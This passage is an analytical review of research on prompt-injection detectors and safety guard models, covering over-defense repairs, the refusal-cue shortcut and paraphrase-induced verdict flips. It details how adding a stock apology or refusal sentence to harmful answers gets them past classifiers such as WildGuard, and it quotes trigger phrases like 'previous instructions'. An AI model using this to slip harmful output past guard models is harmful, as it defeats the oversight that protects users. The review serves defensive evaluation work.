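1. Train a detector in the usual way. They used DeBERTa, a small pretrained language model, and 20 public datasets.
2. Feed the detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so every "injection" verdict is a mistake.
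3. Collect the tokens that the detector flags.
4. Have GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences that contain random combinations of one, two or three of these tokens, and have a language model check that the sentences are harmless.
5. Add the sentences to the training data with the label "harmless", and train a new detector from scratch.

This method doesn't require anyone to guess the suspicious words in advance. A token collected by mistake does little damage, since it only leads to another harmless training sentence. But the check only finds single tokens that trigger the detector on their own. It could miss a trigger phrase like "previous instructions" if neither word sets off the detector separately, and it can't reveal a reliance on position or file format.

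The published list of training data includes only 762 of these new sentences, presumably the ones that passed the check, among about 61,000 harmless examples.

### Attacks in 17 formats

Before this repair, Li, Liu and Xiao noticed that their training data contained few attacks in some formats, such as CSV files. They used GPT-4o-mini to generate 435 more attacks in 17 formats, including emails, JSON, log files and web pages. The results below show the effect of adding these attacks and of the repair, separately and together.

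| Training | NotInject accuracy | Accuracy on ordinary harmless prompts | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic data | 75.22% | 78.53% | 70.17% |
| Basic data + formats | 64.31% | 81.36% | 75.95% |
| Basic data + repair, retrained from scratch | 89.38% | 84.73% | 71.57% |
| Basic data + formats + repair, fine-tuned | 68.14% | 82.11% | 74.81% |
| Basic data + formats + repair, retrained from scratch | 87.32% | 85.74% | 77.39% |

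The new formats raised detection by almost 6 points but cut NotInject accuracy by 11 points. Accuracy on ordinary harmless prompts also rose, so a developer without a test like NotInject would have seen only improvements. Li, Liu and Xiao did not test why this happened, but a plausible explanation is that the new attacks differ in layout but share the same stock phrases, which would make "ignore" and similar words predict the label even better than before.

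The full repair more than made up for the loss, but fine-tuning the existing detector on the new sentences recovered only about 4 points. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already contain the shortcut, which may be why it recovered less.

The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, since the results don't include a measure of variation between training runs. Shire and Kim trained another DeBERTa detector five times with different random seeds, and its false positive rate on a comparable set of harmless prompts had a standard deviation of 8.6 points. The rise in detection from 75.95% to 77.39% is therefore weak evidence of improvement. The 23-point gain on NotInject is less likely to be due to chance, especially since the repair also gained 14 points without the added formats.

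Li, Liu and Xiao call their method "Mitigating Over-defense for Free", but the detector catches fewer attacks as the number of added sentences grows. Going from 500 sentences to 2,000 raised its score on NotInject from 74.63% to 92.63% but lowered the share of attacks it caught from 80.55% to 71.12%. They chose 1,000 because it gave the best average on the same tests they used to report their results, so the final figures are probably slightly too high.

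### Repair data that resembles the test

A more serious problem is that GPT-4o-mini wrote both the repair sentences and the NotInject sentences, following the same instructions. Every sentence in both sets is harmless but contains one, two or three suspicious words. The detector may have learned to recognize the kind of sentence that GPT-4o-mini produces for this request, even though, as Li, Liu and Xiao stress, it was not trained on NotInject or any other dataset made for this problem. It would then do well on NotInject without getting much better at classifying other harmless uses of "ignore".

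The paper's own results on a different test, PINT, partly support this concern. PINT contains harmless prompts that are deliberately hard to classify, and on these the repair raised accuracy from 87.86% to 91.15%. That removed about a quarter of the false positives, compared with almost two thirds on NotInject. However, the PINT prompts don't focus on trigger words, so a repair aimed at those words would be expected to help less there anyway.

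Shire and Kim tested this more directly by adding 419 harmless prompts with security-related language to the training data of two detectors and measuring false positives on two sets of new prompts. The curated set contained 600 prompts written to resemble attacks, much like the added ones. The external set contained the 872 security-related prompts from public collections.

| Detector | Curated prompts: before | Curated prompts: after | External prompts: before | External prompts: after |
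|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 48.1% | 0.1% | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | 48.4% | 1.2% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The added prompts almost eliminated false positives on the curated set, but DeBERTa's false positive rate on the external set hardly changed. Using 100, 200, 300 or all 419 prompts made no consistent difference to that rate. No threshold that kept F1 on ordinary test data at 95% or more brought it below 22.6% on average.

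This is good evidence that a repair can work on the kind of test it was designed for and fail on others. It doesn't show that Li, Liu and Xiao's method would fail equally badly, because Shire and Kim chose their added prompts differently and did not check individual tokens. Their training data was also unusual because GPT-4o-mini had reworded all the harmless prompts from public collections. The detectors may have learned to treat GPT-4o-mini's style as a sign of harmlessness, which would make them more likely to flag prompts that real users wrote. The obvious next step seems to be adding harmless prompts that resemble the external set, which Shire and Kim did not try.

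Some of the remaining false positives probably come from sentence structure rather than single words. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of the external prompts that used constructions such as "act as a" or "imagine you are", compared with 24.7% of the others. These constructions are common in harmless requests for role-play or fiction. A token-by-token check would probably miss them, because "act" and "imagine" are ordinary words on their own.

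### PIGuard and newer detectors

The published version of the work, *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), renamed InjecGuard as PIGuard. Zhuowen Liu found that the models released under the two names gave identical scores on every text he tested. The detector is still in use, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, lists about 18,000 downloads in a month.

Zhuowen Liu tested PIGuard on the text that AI agents read while using software tools. To ensure the text was harmless, he ran the correct sequence of tool calls for 97 tasks from AgentDojo, an agent benchmark, without any attack. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the outputs, enough to interrupt 59.8% of the tasks. It gave the maximum injection score of 1.00 to an output containing only a notice that a password had been updated.

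That message contains no obvious trigger word, but it is laid out like structured data. PIGuard may have learned to flag such layouts from the 435 added attacks, which came without harmless examples in the same formats. This is only a guess, and ProtectAI v2, which Protect AI trained on its own data, flagged a similar 30.1%.

One of the two attack tests behind PIGuard's 77.39% detection rate in the earlier table uses BIPIA, a dataset also used to train PIGuard. Zhuowen Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA texts in the training data, half of them attacks. Li, Liu and Xiao used BIPIA's training portion and tested on other examples, so this is not outright leakage, but the test does not measure how well PIGuard detects attacks from a dataset it wasn't trained on. In AgentDojo, PIGuard caught only 2.1% of injections with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless outputs.

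Newer detectors have fewer false positives on NotInject. The original Prompt Guard flagged all 113 sentences containing three trigger words, while Prompt Guard 2 flagged 11.5% of them in a test by Li, Yu and colleagues. Prompt Guard 2 also flagged at most 0.6% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs. But on Shire and Kim's ordinary test data, it caught only 36.9% of injections at its default threshold, so at least part of the improvement may come from flagging less text overall.

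Handwritten rules can have the same problem as trained detectors. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a rule-based detector that flagged 3 of the 339 NotInject sentences. After its developers added a rule that also matches synonyms, it flagged 13. The new rule flagged harmless requests that combine a verb like "show" with a noun like "instructions", such as a question about a chemistry demonstration. Matching more words made the detector harder to evade by rewording, but it still didn't check what the instructions were for.

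## Refusal phrases that make harmful answers look safe

Stock phrases can also mislead a classifier that checks an AI system's answers. AI systems usually decline harmful requests in a few standard ways, such as apologizing and saying they can't help, so in training data these phrases appear almost entirely in harmless answers. The classifier can then learn to pass an answer because it contains one, even if the rest is harmful. Feng, Zang and colleagues call this the refusal-cue shortcut in *When Refusal Looks Safe*. When they added a single refusal sentence to the start of harmful answers, WildGuard passed more than half of the ones it had caught before.

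### Refusals in the training data

Feng and colleagues first counted the labels on answers to harmful prompts in two datasets, WildGuardMix and GR-Train. GR-Train is the training data for GuardReasoner, a family of guard models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Answer to a harmful prompt | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, labeled harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
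| Refuses, labeled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Complies, labeled harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Complies, labeled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

None of WildGuardMix's 10,651 refusals are labeled "harmful", and only 114 of GR-Train's 19,750 are (0.58%). Labeling every refusal harmless and every compliant answer harmful would be right for 89% of these answers in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train. But the GR-Train count doesn't independently confirm the WildGuardMix count, because Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, took 86,759 of their 127,544 training examples from WildGuard's training set.

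The imbalance arises because Rao and colleagues sent their prompts to several language models with an added instruction either to refuse or to comply, so most answers do only one of the two. The zero also comes partly from how they defined the labels. Under their guidelines for human annotators, an answer that first refuses and then complies is not a refusal, and they told GPT-4 to judge whether an answer is harmful only when it does not refuse. With labels like these, the count of harmful refusals would be at or near zero no matter how many harmful answers contained a refusal phrase. Counting the refusal phrases in the 8,341 harmful answers would be a more direct check, but Feng and colleagues don't report that count.

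A refusal phrase doesn't show whether an answer is harmful, because an answer can apologize and then give the dangerous information anyway. Deleting the apology from an answer that only declines doesn't make it harmful either. Refusal phrases also aren't a very good way to recognize refusals. On WildGuardTest, a list of refusal keywords that Rao and colleagues tried detected refusals with an F1 of 66.3%, compared with 88.6% for WildGuard.

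### Adding one sentence to a harmful answer

Feng and colleagues tested nine guard models: WildGuard, two sizes each of GuardReasoner, Llama Guard 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and two NVIDIA models trained on Aegis 2.0 data. They used the 282 harmful answers in WildGuardTest and the 394 in the Aegis 2.0 test set. They inserted a refusal sentence at the beginning, middle or end of each answer, without splitting any existing sentence, and changed nothing else. This reverses cue ablation by adding a misleading cue while keeping the harmful content.

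The experiment used three refusal sentences based on the most frequent ones in WildGuardMix. It also used three control sentences, inserted at the beginning of the answers, to check whether any added sentence would have the same effect. The controls were an announcement of the requested information, a statement that the topic involved safety considerations, and a statement that Paris is the capital of France.

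Their measure is the detection failure rate. For a given position, it is

failure rate = (harmful answers flagged as written but passed with at least one of the three sentences) / (all harmful answers)

The failure rate counts only harmful answers that the guard model catches as written but misses once a refusal sentence is added, so it can't exceed the model's recall. WildGuard caught 190 of the 282 harmful answers as written, a recall of 67.38%, and missed about 106 of those 190 once a refusal sentence was added. Its failure rate was therefore 37.72% of all the harmful answers, or 56% of the ones it had caught. The table gives the results for refusal sentences added at the beginning of WildGuardTest answers.

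| Guard model | Recall | Failure rate, refusal sentences | Failure rate, control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.38% | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.11% | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.53% | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.18% | 18.09% | 4.61% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.41% | 6.38% | 4.26% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 76.60% | 8.87% | 4.96% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81.21% | 6.03% | 3.90% |
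| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B (NVIDIA) | 71.28% | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B (NVIDIA) | 64.89% | 4.93% | 3.55% |

The evidence is very clear for WildGuard and fairly clear for both GuardReasoner models and the smaller Llama Guard 3. For the larger Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, refusal sentences raised the failure rate only about two percentage points above the controls, which is not much more than for NVIDIA's models. However, one control, the sentence about safety considerations, is not quite neutral because it reads like a mild disclaimer, and it accounted for nearly all of Qwen3Guard's control failures. The effect of the refusal sentences looks somewhat bigger when compared with the sentence about Paris alone, which had a failure rate of 0.71% for the larger Qwen3Guard.

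The shortcut also appears when the refusal sentence comes later in an answer. On the Aegis 2.0 test set, WildGuard's failure rate was 54.82% with the sentence at the beginning and 59.39% with it at the end. Position made more difference for the smaller Llama Guard 3, whose failure rate was 8.12% with the sentence at the beginning and 39.09% with it at the end. There are no control results for the middle or end, so some of the failures there may come from adding any sentence.

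Within each family, the smaller model was usually worse. The average gap across both test sets and all three positions was 6.27 points for GuardReasoner, 7.46 for Llama Guard 3 and 7.00 for Qwen3Guard. But size doesn't explain the differences between families. WildGuard did worst, although it has seven billion parameters. The smallest model, Qwen3Guard 0.6B, had about half the failure rate of GuardReasoner 8B when the refusal phrase came at the beginning of WildGuardTest answers.

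These rates also understate the worst case because they cover only three sentences. With six sentences, GuardReasoner 1B's failure rate rose from 21.71% to 28.11%, though WildGuard's barely changed.

### More than a single keyword

Feng and colleagues built up two of the refusals piece by piece and tested each version on WildGuard to find out which part of the sentence matters.

| Text added at the beginning | Failure rate |
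|---|---|
| "fulfill your request" | 0.00% |
| "I cannot" | 4.63% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 9.96% |
| The same refusal, complete | 21.35% |
| "I apologize" | 7.12% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 16.01% |
| The same refusal with apology, complete | 37.72% |

WildGuard fails more often as the refusal becomes more complete, so it must be responding to more than individual words like "cannot" or "apologize". Feng and colleagues conclude that it is sensitive to how fully the text expresses a refusal. But a more complete refusal is also closer to a stock sentence from the training data, and complete refusals worded differently had quite different failure rates. WildGuard probably relies on both the stock wording and the general idea of a refusal.

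One possible explanation is that WildGuard classifies the whole answer as a refusal. Feng and colleagues could check this because WildGuard gives a separate verdict on whether an answer is a refusal. For 51.52% of the harmful answers, at least one of the three sentences changed that verdict from "compliance" to "refusal", which is wrong by Rao and colleagues' own definition. This error may then make a "harmless" verdict more likely, because WildGuard outputs the refusal verdict before the harm verdict, and a language model's later words depend on its earlier ones. In WildGuardMix, every refusal of a harmful prompt is labeled "harmless".

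This can't be the whole explanation. When a refusal sentence changed WildGuard's harm verdict, the refusal verdict also changed in only 61.6% of cases. For Qwen3Guard 8B, the figure was only 18.6%. In the remaining cases, WildGuard judged the answer safe without changing its verdict on whether the answer was a refusal. Rao and colleagues also trained a version of WildGuard that judges only whether an answer is harmful. Its F1 was nearly the same as the original's on WildGuardTest, but about six points lower on average on other test sets. Testing that version with refusal sentences would show how much the separate refusal verdict contributes.

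### Whether the training data caused it

The results are consistent with the data imbalance causing the shortcut. All three guard models trained on the audited datasets failed at least 10 points more often with refusal sentences than with controls. For NVIDIA's two models, which were trained on Aegis 2.0 data, the difference was at most 1.4 points. Their recall was similar to WildGuard's, so having fewer correct verdicts to lose doesn't explain the smaller difference.

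Feng and colleagues point to 5,200 answers added to the Aegis 2.0 data. The original answers came from an early Mistral model that complied with many harmful requests, so the data contained few refusals. Ghosh and colleagues therefore had Google's Gemma 2 write answers that avoid the harmful request. Some refuse directly, while others offer different help, explain the possible consequences, give educational information or steer the conversation to a safer topic. Because these harmless answers vary so much, a stock refusal phrase is less useful for predicting the label.

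That is plausible, but all 5,200 answers are labelled "safe", and Ghosh and colleagues' policy is to label refusals of harmful prompts as safe. The Aegis 2.0 data therefore still links refusals with harmlessness, and adding thousands of refusals could have strengthened the link. NotInject's developers corrected their detector's training data by adding examples in which the suspicious cue goes with the opposite label, but the Aegis 2.0 data has not been corrected in this way.

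The guard models also differ in other ways, any of which could affect how they react to refusal phrases. WildGuard started from a Mistral model. According to NVIDIA, Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 started from Llama 3.1 and was trained with LoRA. Training with LoRA might limit how much the model learns from accidental patterns in the data. NVIDIA's *nemotron content safety reasoning 4b* describes a model based on Google's Gemma 3 and trained on reasoning written by a Qwen model.

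Existing models make a cleaner comparison possible. Ghosh and colleagues trained a guard model on the Aegis 2.0 data with and without the 5,200 answers. Average F1 on other test sets was 0.808 with the answers and 0.803 without them, but the researchers did not test the effect of adding a refusal sentence. If both versions were equally resistant to it, the added answers could not explain the low failure rates.

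Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, trained the same Llama 3.1 model on either WildGuardMix or Aegis 2.0, with reasoning in both cases. The two versions had almost the same average F1 on safety benchmarks, 0.841 and 0.846, so these scores don't show which version is more likely to rely on refusal phrases. Running Feng and colleagues' test on both versions would compare the datasets with the base model held constant.

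The most direct experiment would be to insert refusal sentences into some of WildGuardMix's harmful answers, keep the label "harmful", and retrain WildGuard. A lower failure rate would support the causal claim and provide a simple fix. Feng and colleagues did not retrain any of the models.

General language models also seem to have a similar weakness, even without such guard-model training. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 models to compare the safety of two answers that were identical except that one began with an apology and a refusal. The correct verdict was a tie. They measured how often each model rated the apologetic version safer, minus how often it rated the original safer. The result was 97% for GPT-4 Turbo and between 39% and 83% for eight other models. Cohere's Command R favored the original, at −49%, and the larger Command R Plus was close to neutral,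 at −2%.

Adding the apology had much less effect when the models compared answers from two different AI systems, shifting one system's share of wins by at most 15 percentage points. The strongest preferences in the first test may therefore have arisen partly because the answers differed only in the apology. Bigger models also weren't consistently less prone to this shortcut. GPT-4o favored the apology more than its smaller version did, whereas Claude 3 Sonnet favored it less than the smaller Claude 3 Haiku.

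So a guard model may already tend to classify answers containing apologies as safe before its developers train it on examples like WildGuard's. The imbalance in WildGuardMix probably strengthens that tendency, but comparing nine existing models can't show by how much.

### Switching off parts of the model

Feng and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcut from seven of the guard models without retraining their weights. They left out NVIDIA's two because their failure rates were already low. The method, adapted from an earlier one called SafeSeek, looks for the parts of the model that carry the shortcut. These can be attention heads, which bring information from other tokens into the processing of a given token, or neurons, which process the information at each token. It works as follows:

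1. Keep all the model's weights fixed and give every attention head and neuron a gate that is either on or off.
2. Form two partial models, one from the parts whose gates are on and the other from the parts whose gates are off.
3. Adjust the gates so that the "on" model gives the original verdicts on 150 ordinary answers, half of them refusals. At the same time, the "off" model should give the original model's mistaken verdicts on harmful answers with a refusal sentence added. For most models there were 300 such examples.
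4. Penalize the number of parts in the "off" model, so that it stays small.
5. Permanently disable the parts in the "off" model.

The quantity that training minimizes is

L = 10 · L_correct(M) + L_shortcut(1 − M) + 10 · L_sparse

*M* is the set of gates, with 1 for on and 0 for off, so 1 − *M* reverses them. The first two terms measure how far each partial model is from its target verdicts, and the third measures how many parts are off. A gate that jumps between 0 and 1 gives training no gradual signal to follow, so the method calculates each adjustment using a smooth value between 0 and 1. GuardReasoner needed different examples because its written reasoning varies, so Feng and colleagues contrasted a refusal sentence that changed the verdict with one that didn't for the same harmful answer.

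The repair disabled between 0.7% and 8.6% of the heads and neurons. On WildGuardTest, the average failure rate with the refusal sentence at the beginning fell from 16.39% to 3.44%, and WildGuard's fell from 37.72% to 2.85%. The average also fell from 7.66% to 2.28% with the sentence in the middle and from 12.17% to 2.82% with it at the end, even though all the training examples had it at the beginning. On BeaverTails, which was not used to choose the gates, the average fell from 17.00% to 4.00% with the sentence at the beginning. The same parts of each model therefore seem to matter across positions and datasets. GuardReasoner improved least, with failure rates after the repair of 11.70% for the smaller model and 8.51% for the larger one.

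The repaired models also still recognized real refusals. Across the five models that report refusals, average F1 on that task fell from 87.06% to 86.58%.

### How much of the gain comes from flagging more

A low failure rate doesn't show that the repair worked, because a guard model that flags every answer has a failure rate of zero, and so does one that flags nothing, since it has no correct verdicts to lose. WildGuard moved toward the second case when Feng and colleagues disabled only neurons. Its failure rate with refusal phrases at the beginning fell to zero, but its recall fell from 67.38% to 30.14%.

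With both heads and neurons included, recall rose for six of the seven models on WildGuardTest, and average F1 fell by only 0.30 points. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary performance is broadly intact. But F1 can stay the same while recall rises and precision falls. They don't report precision, but it follows from the other two:

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1)

Before the repair, the smaller Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.6679 and a recall of 0.6418, which gives a precision of 0.6679 × 0.6418 / (2 × 0.6418 − 0.6679), or 69.6%. The same calculation gives 56.5% after the repair. WildGuardTest has 282 harmful and 1,406 harmless answers in this experiment, so the number of false positives can also be calculated.

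| Guard model | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.4% | 72.0% | 86.8% | 81.2% | 29 | 47 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.1% | 76.6% | 83.3% | 75.5% | 42 | 70 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.5% | 78.0% | 83.5% | 83.3% | 42 | 44 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.2% | 77.3% | 69.6% | 56.5% | 79 | 168 |
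| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.4% | 77.3% | 82.6% | 70.8% | 37 | 90 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 76.6% | 73.4% | 76.1% | 73.4% | 68 | 75 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81.2% | 82.3% | 76.8% | 76.3% | 69 | 72 |

Both Llama Guard 3 models became much more likely to flag answers. The smaller one caught 37 more harmful answers but wrongly flagged 89 more harmless ones. If 1% of answers were harmful, its precision would fall from about 10% to 6%.

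The larger GuardReasoner gives better evidence that the repair works. Its failure rate fell from 15.96% to 8.51% with only two more false positives. Qwen3Guard's false positives hardly changed on WildGuardTest either, but on the Aegis 2.0 test set, the smaller Qwen3Guard model's false positives rose from 58 to 102, by the same calculation. WildGuard's result is in between, with 18 more false positives on WildGuardTest but about 98 fewer failures. Flagging more often could explain some of that improvement, but probably not most of it.

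The control sentences give another reason to doubt the Llama Guard 3 results. Before the repair, the sentence about Paris alone changed the smaller model's verdict on 7 of the 282 harmful answers. After the repair, all three refusal sentences together changed the verdict on only one. If the repair had removed only the special effect of refusals, the failure rate should have fallen to about the rate for an unrelated sentence, not below it. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the repair made "harmful" verdicts harder to change in general. Repeating the control test on the repaired models would test this.

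The training method may be responsible. All the mistaken verdicts that the "off" model learns to reproduce are "harmless", so parts that push the guard model toward "harmless" on any text would help reproduce them. Disabling those parts would remove the shortcut but also make the guard model flag more text. The 150 ordinary answers are supposed to prevent this, but only some of them are both compliant and harmless, the kind most likely to become new false positives.

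A fair comparison would lower the threshold of the original Llama Guard 3 until it flagged 168 harmless answers, as many as the repaired version, and then measure its failure rate again. If that rate were also close to zero, an operator could get the same protection just by lowering the threshold. Adding many more harmless answers to the 150 would test whether the method can remove the shortcut without the extra false positives.

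## Paraphrases that change the verdict

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a guard model score the probability that each of two refusals was safe. "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" got 0.98, and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" got 0.41. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would block the second refusal, although both only decline to answer. In the previous section, refusal phrases misled guard models when researchers added them to harmful answers, but here only the wording of the refusal differs. The word "unsafe" is a likely cause, but mentioning harm doesn't always produce a low score. Llama Guard 3 gave an average of 0.999 to a refusal that mentions "harmful discussions".

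### Building the paraphrase sets

The paraphrase test comes from an earlier workshop paper, Pinneri and Louizos's *When Meaning Doesn't Matter*. The later paper adds a fix and tests six public guard models: two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma.

The prompts came from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset of implicit hate speech. Qwen 1.5 4B, a small Alibaba language model, answered them and reworded each answer several times. The set kept only the rewordings that the same model judged to mean the same as the original.

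The main measure is the label flip rate:

label flip rate = (originals with at least one paraphrase that gets the opposite verdict) / (all originals)

An original counts as flipped if any of its paraphrases changes the verdict, so the share of flipped originals rises with the number of paraphrases per original. If each of ten paraphrases had an independent 5% chance of changing the verdict, about 40% of the originals would count as flipped.

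Pinneri and Louizos calculated the rate separately for three confidence bins. An original is confidently unsafe if it scores 0.25 or less, confidently safe if it scores 0.75 or more, and ambiguous in between.

| Guard model | Confidently safe | Ambiguous | Confidently unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.25% | 83.33% | 50.00% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.80% | 76.92% | 75.00% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.06% | 23.55% | 60.00% |
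| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.77% | 48.58% | 35.71% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.58% | 50.00% | 38.90% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.49% | 51.35% | 53.12% |

Flips in the ambiguous bin are unsurprising, since a small change in score can cross the threshold. Flips in the last column are more worrying, because there the score rose from 0.25 or less to at least 0.5.

But that column is probably based on very few answers. Pinneri and Louizos don't report the size of the bins, but 35.71% is 5 out of 14 and 53.12% is 17 out of 32. The other four percentages match or very nearly match fractions with denominators of 18 or less. Bins with hundreds of originals would rarely produce such simple fractions, so these probably hold a few dozen at most. The confidently safe bins are far larger, since a rate of 0.06% requires at least about 1,500 originals.

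Some of the difference between the columns may also be regression to the mean. When nearly all answers score high, a very low score may be partly due to chance, and paraphrases of that answer will then tend to score higher.

### Pulling the scores toward one target

The repair is consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar scores to different versions of the same text. It needs no labels. For a set of *n* paraphrases with safety scores p₁ to pₙ, the method calculates one target score p̂ for the whole set and minimizes

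L = (1/n) · Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

This is the average distance between the scores and the target. Pinneri and Louizos trained with LoRA on paraphrase sets that they selected partly by how much the scores varied.

The choice of target matters a great deal. Suppose a guard model gives seven paraphrases of one answer these scores:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
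| Log-odds | −2.20 | −1.39 | −1.10 | −0.85 | 2.20 | 2.94 | 3.89 |

The mean score is 0.53 and the median is 0.30. Pinneri and Louizos's own "skew-aware" target takes more steps. It first converts each score to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out scores close to 0 and 1. It then measures Bowley skewness, which compares the quartiles Q1 and Q3 with the median:

skewness = (Q1 + Q3 − 2 · median) / (Q3 − Q1)

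With seven values, one common convention is to take the second, fourth and sixth as Q1, the median and Q3. The skewness is then (−1.39 + 2.94 + 1.70) / (2.94 + 1.39) = 0.75. A positive value means the longer tail is on the safe side, so the method uses a low target, such as the 25th percentile, which here is −1.39, or a safety score of 0.20. The target would be around the 75th percentile if the longer tail were on the unsafe side, and around the 40th if the set were roughly symmetric.

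Training toward the mean would teach the guard model to pass all seven paraphrases, although it had flagged four of them. Most confident flips go from unsafe to safe, so the mean of such a set lies above the original's score. This upward drift could easily build up during training, because the method recalculates the target from the model's current scores at every step and has no labels to correct it.

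The results fit this explanation. After training with the mean, some guard models no longer rated anything confidently unsafe. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of answers that people labeled for safety, fell by an average of 0.7% for the larger models and 1.3% for the smaller ones. Training with the median lowered accuracy by 0.6% and 1.5%, while training with the skew-aware target raised it by 2.8% and 2.4%.

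The skew-aware target follows the larger cluster of scores, whether or not that cluster is right. If a guard model passes five of seven versions of a harmful answer, the target will probably be high, and training will teach the model to pass the other two as well.

### Results after training

The table gives the results with the skew-aware target. The changes in accuracy are relative to the original accuracy.

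| Guard model | Average flip rate before | After | Change | BeaverTails accuracy before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.53% | 24.66% | −45% | 72.49% | 74.54% | +2.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.91% | 18.18% | −64% | 68.72% | 72.03% | +4.8% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.87% | 9.14% | −67% | 80.77% | 82.89% | +2.6% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.36% | 15.21% | −46% | 79.94% | 79.81% | −0.2% |
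| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.82% | 15.65% | −48% | 47.73% | 49.06% | +2.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 34.99% | 6.54% | −81% | 47.96% | 49.12% | +2.4% |

The average flip rate weights the three bins equally, so a bin with perhaps 14 originals counts as much as one with more than a thousand. The falls in that average may therefore be less impressive than they look.

The bins also hold different originals before and after training, because originals are sorted by each model's own scores. This matters when comparing flip rates, including those Pinneri and Louizos report for originals split only at the threshold of 0.5. For the smaller Llama Guard 3, the flip rate among originals it rated unsafe fell from 79.49% to 36.78% after training. The simplest fractions that match are 31 out of 39 and 32 out of 87. If those are the real counts, about as many unsafe originals flipped as before, and the rate fell because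 the trained model rated more than twice as many originals unsafe.

Among originals that the same model rated safe, the flip rate rose from 1.29% to 2.90%. If there were about 1,900 originals, a total consistent with the smallest published rates, the number that flipped in either direction would have risen from about 55 to 85. These counts are guesses from rounded percentages. But the published flip rates for safe originals rose in five of the six guard models, and the great majority of originals were rated safe. So the training may have brought the scores closer together without reducing the total number of changed verdicts.

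The gains on BeaverTails are better evidence of improvement because they depend on human labels. But they are small, and part of them may come from a general shift toward "unsafe", which would help any guard model that had been passing too much harmful content. ShieldGemma's verdicts became more consistent, but they were right less than half the time both before and after training.

### Unseen styles

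Pinneri and Louizos also tested the trained models on answers rewritten in four styles not used in training: Shakespearean English, legalese, overly dramatic prose and pirate talk. They conclude that the gains carry over to new styles.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe: before | After | Confidently safe: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.33% | 37.04% | 6.47% | 10.04% |
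| Llama Guard 3 1B | 84.85% | 27.27% | 13.26% | 17.04% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 20.00% | 16.67% | 18.90% | 26.85% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 27.27% | 16.67% | 49.44% | 30.29% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42.31% | 18.18% | 9.69% | 3.97% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 54.55% | 25.00% | 11.52% | 10.18% |

The conclusion holds for ShieldGemma and the smaller Granite Guardian. For the other three models, changed verdicts became rarer among originals confidently rated unsafe but more common among those confidently rated safe. If the safe bins are again much larger, these models probably changed their verdicts more often overall.

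Some of these additional flips may not be mistakes. One original in the paper claims that women avoid computer science because it is hard. The larger Llama Guard 3 scored it 0.94 before training and 0.44 afterwards, which is arguably an improvement. If a model passes a hateful original and flags its pirate version, it is right about the pirate version. Human labels for the ToxiGen answers would show how often such flips occur.

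### Whether the paraphrases keep their meaning

A changed verdict is an error only if the two texts mean the same thing. Qwen 1.5 4B both wrote the paraphrases and checked that they did. Pinneri and Louizos tested it as a judge on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. Of the pairs it accepted as equivalent, 64% had a rating of at least 4. This precision rose to 92% when they kept only judgments in which the model was at least 98% confident, but that left 24 pairs and missed more than 93% of the true matches. They describe this filter as optional. Precision might be higher on the actual paraphrases, since most attempts to reword a sentence probably preserve its meaning.

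Some of the published examples are doubtful paraphrases. One pairs "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access", but the second sentence still allows authorized people in. The larger Llama Guard 3 gave the two sentences safety scores of 0.21 and 0.90 before training, and 0.12 and 0.44 afterwards. Training brought the scores closer, but the model now flags the second sentence, which looks like ordinary security advice. In another pair, a formal statement that people must return to their national jurisdictions becomes "They should go back to their own country", a familiar xenophobic phrase. A good classifier might reasonably rate the second version as less safe.

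Language models also tend to soften offensive text when they reword it. In *What's Taboo for You?* (2025), experts classified sentences before and after GPT-4o-mini paraphrased them. 87.1% of the polite sentences stayed in the same class, compared with 37.9% of the derogatory ones and 15.6% of those in the most offensive class. If Qwen also softened the text it paraphrased, some of the flips from unsafe to safe were correct. Softening would also help explain why originals confidently classified as unsafe flipped so much more often than safe ones.

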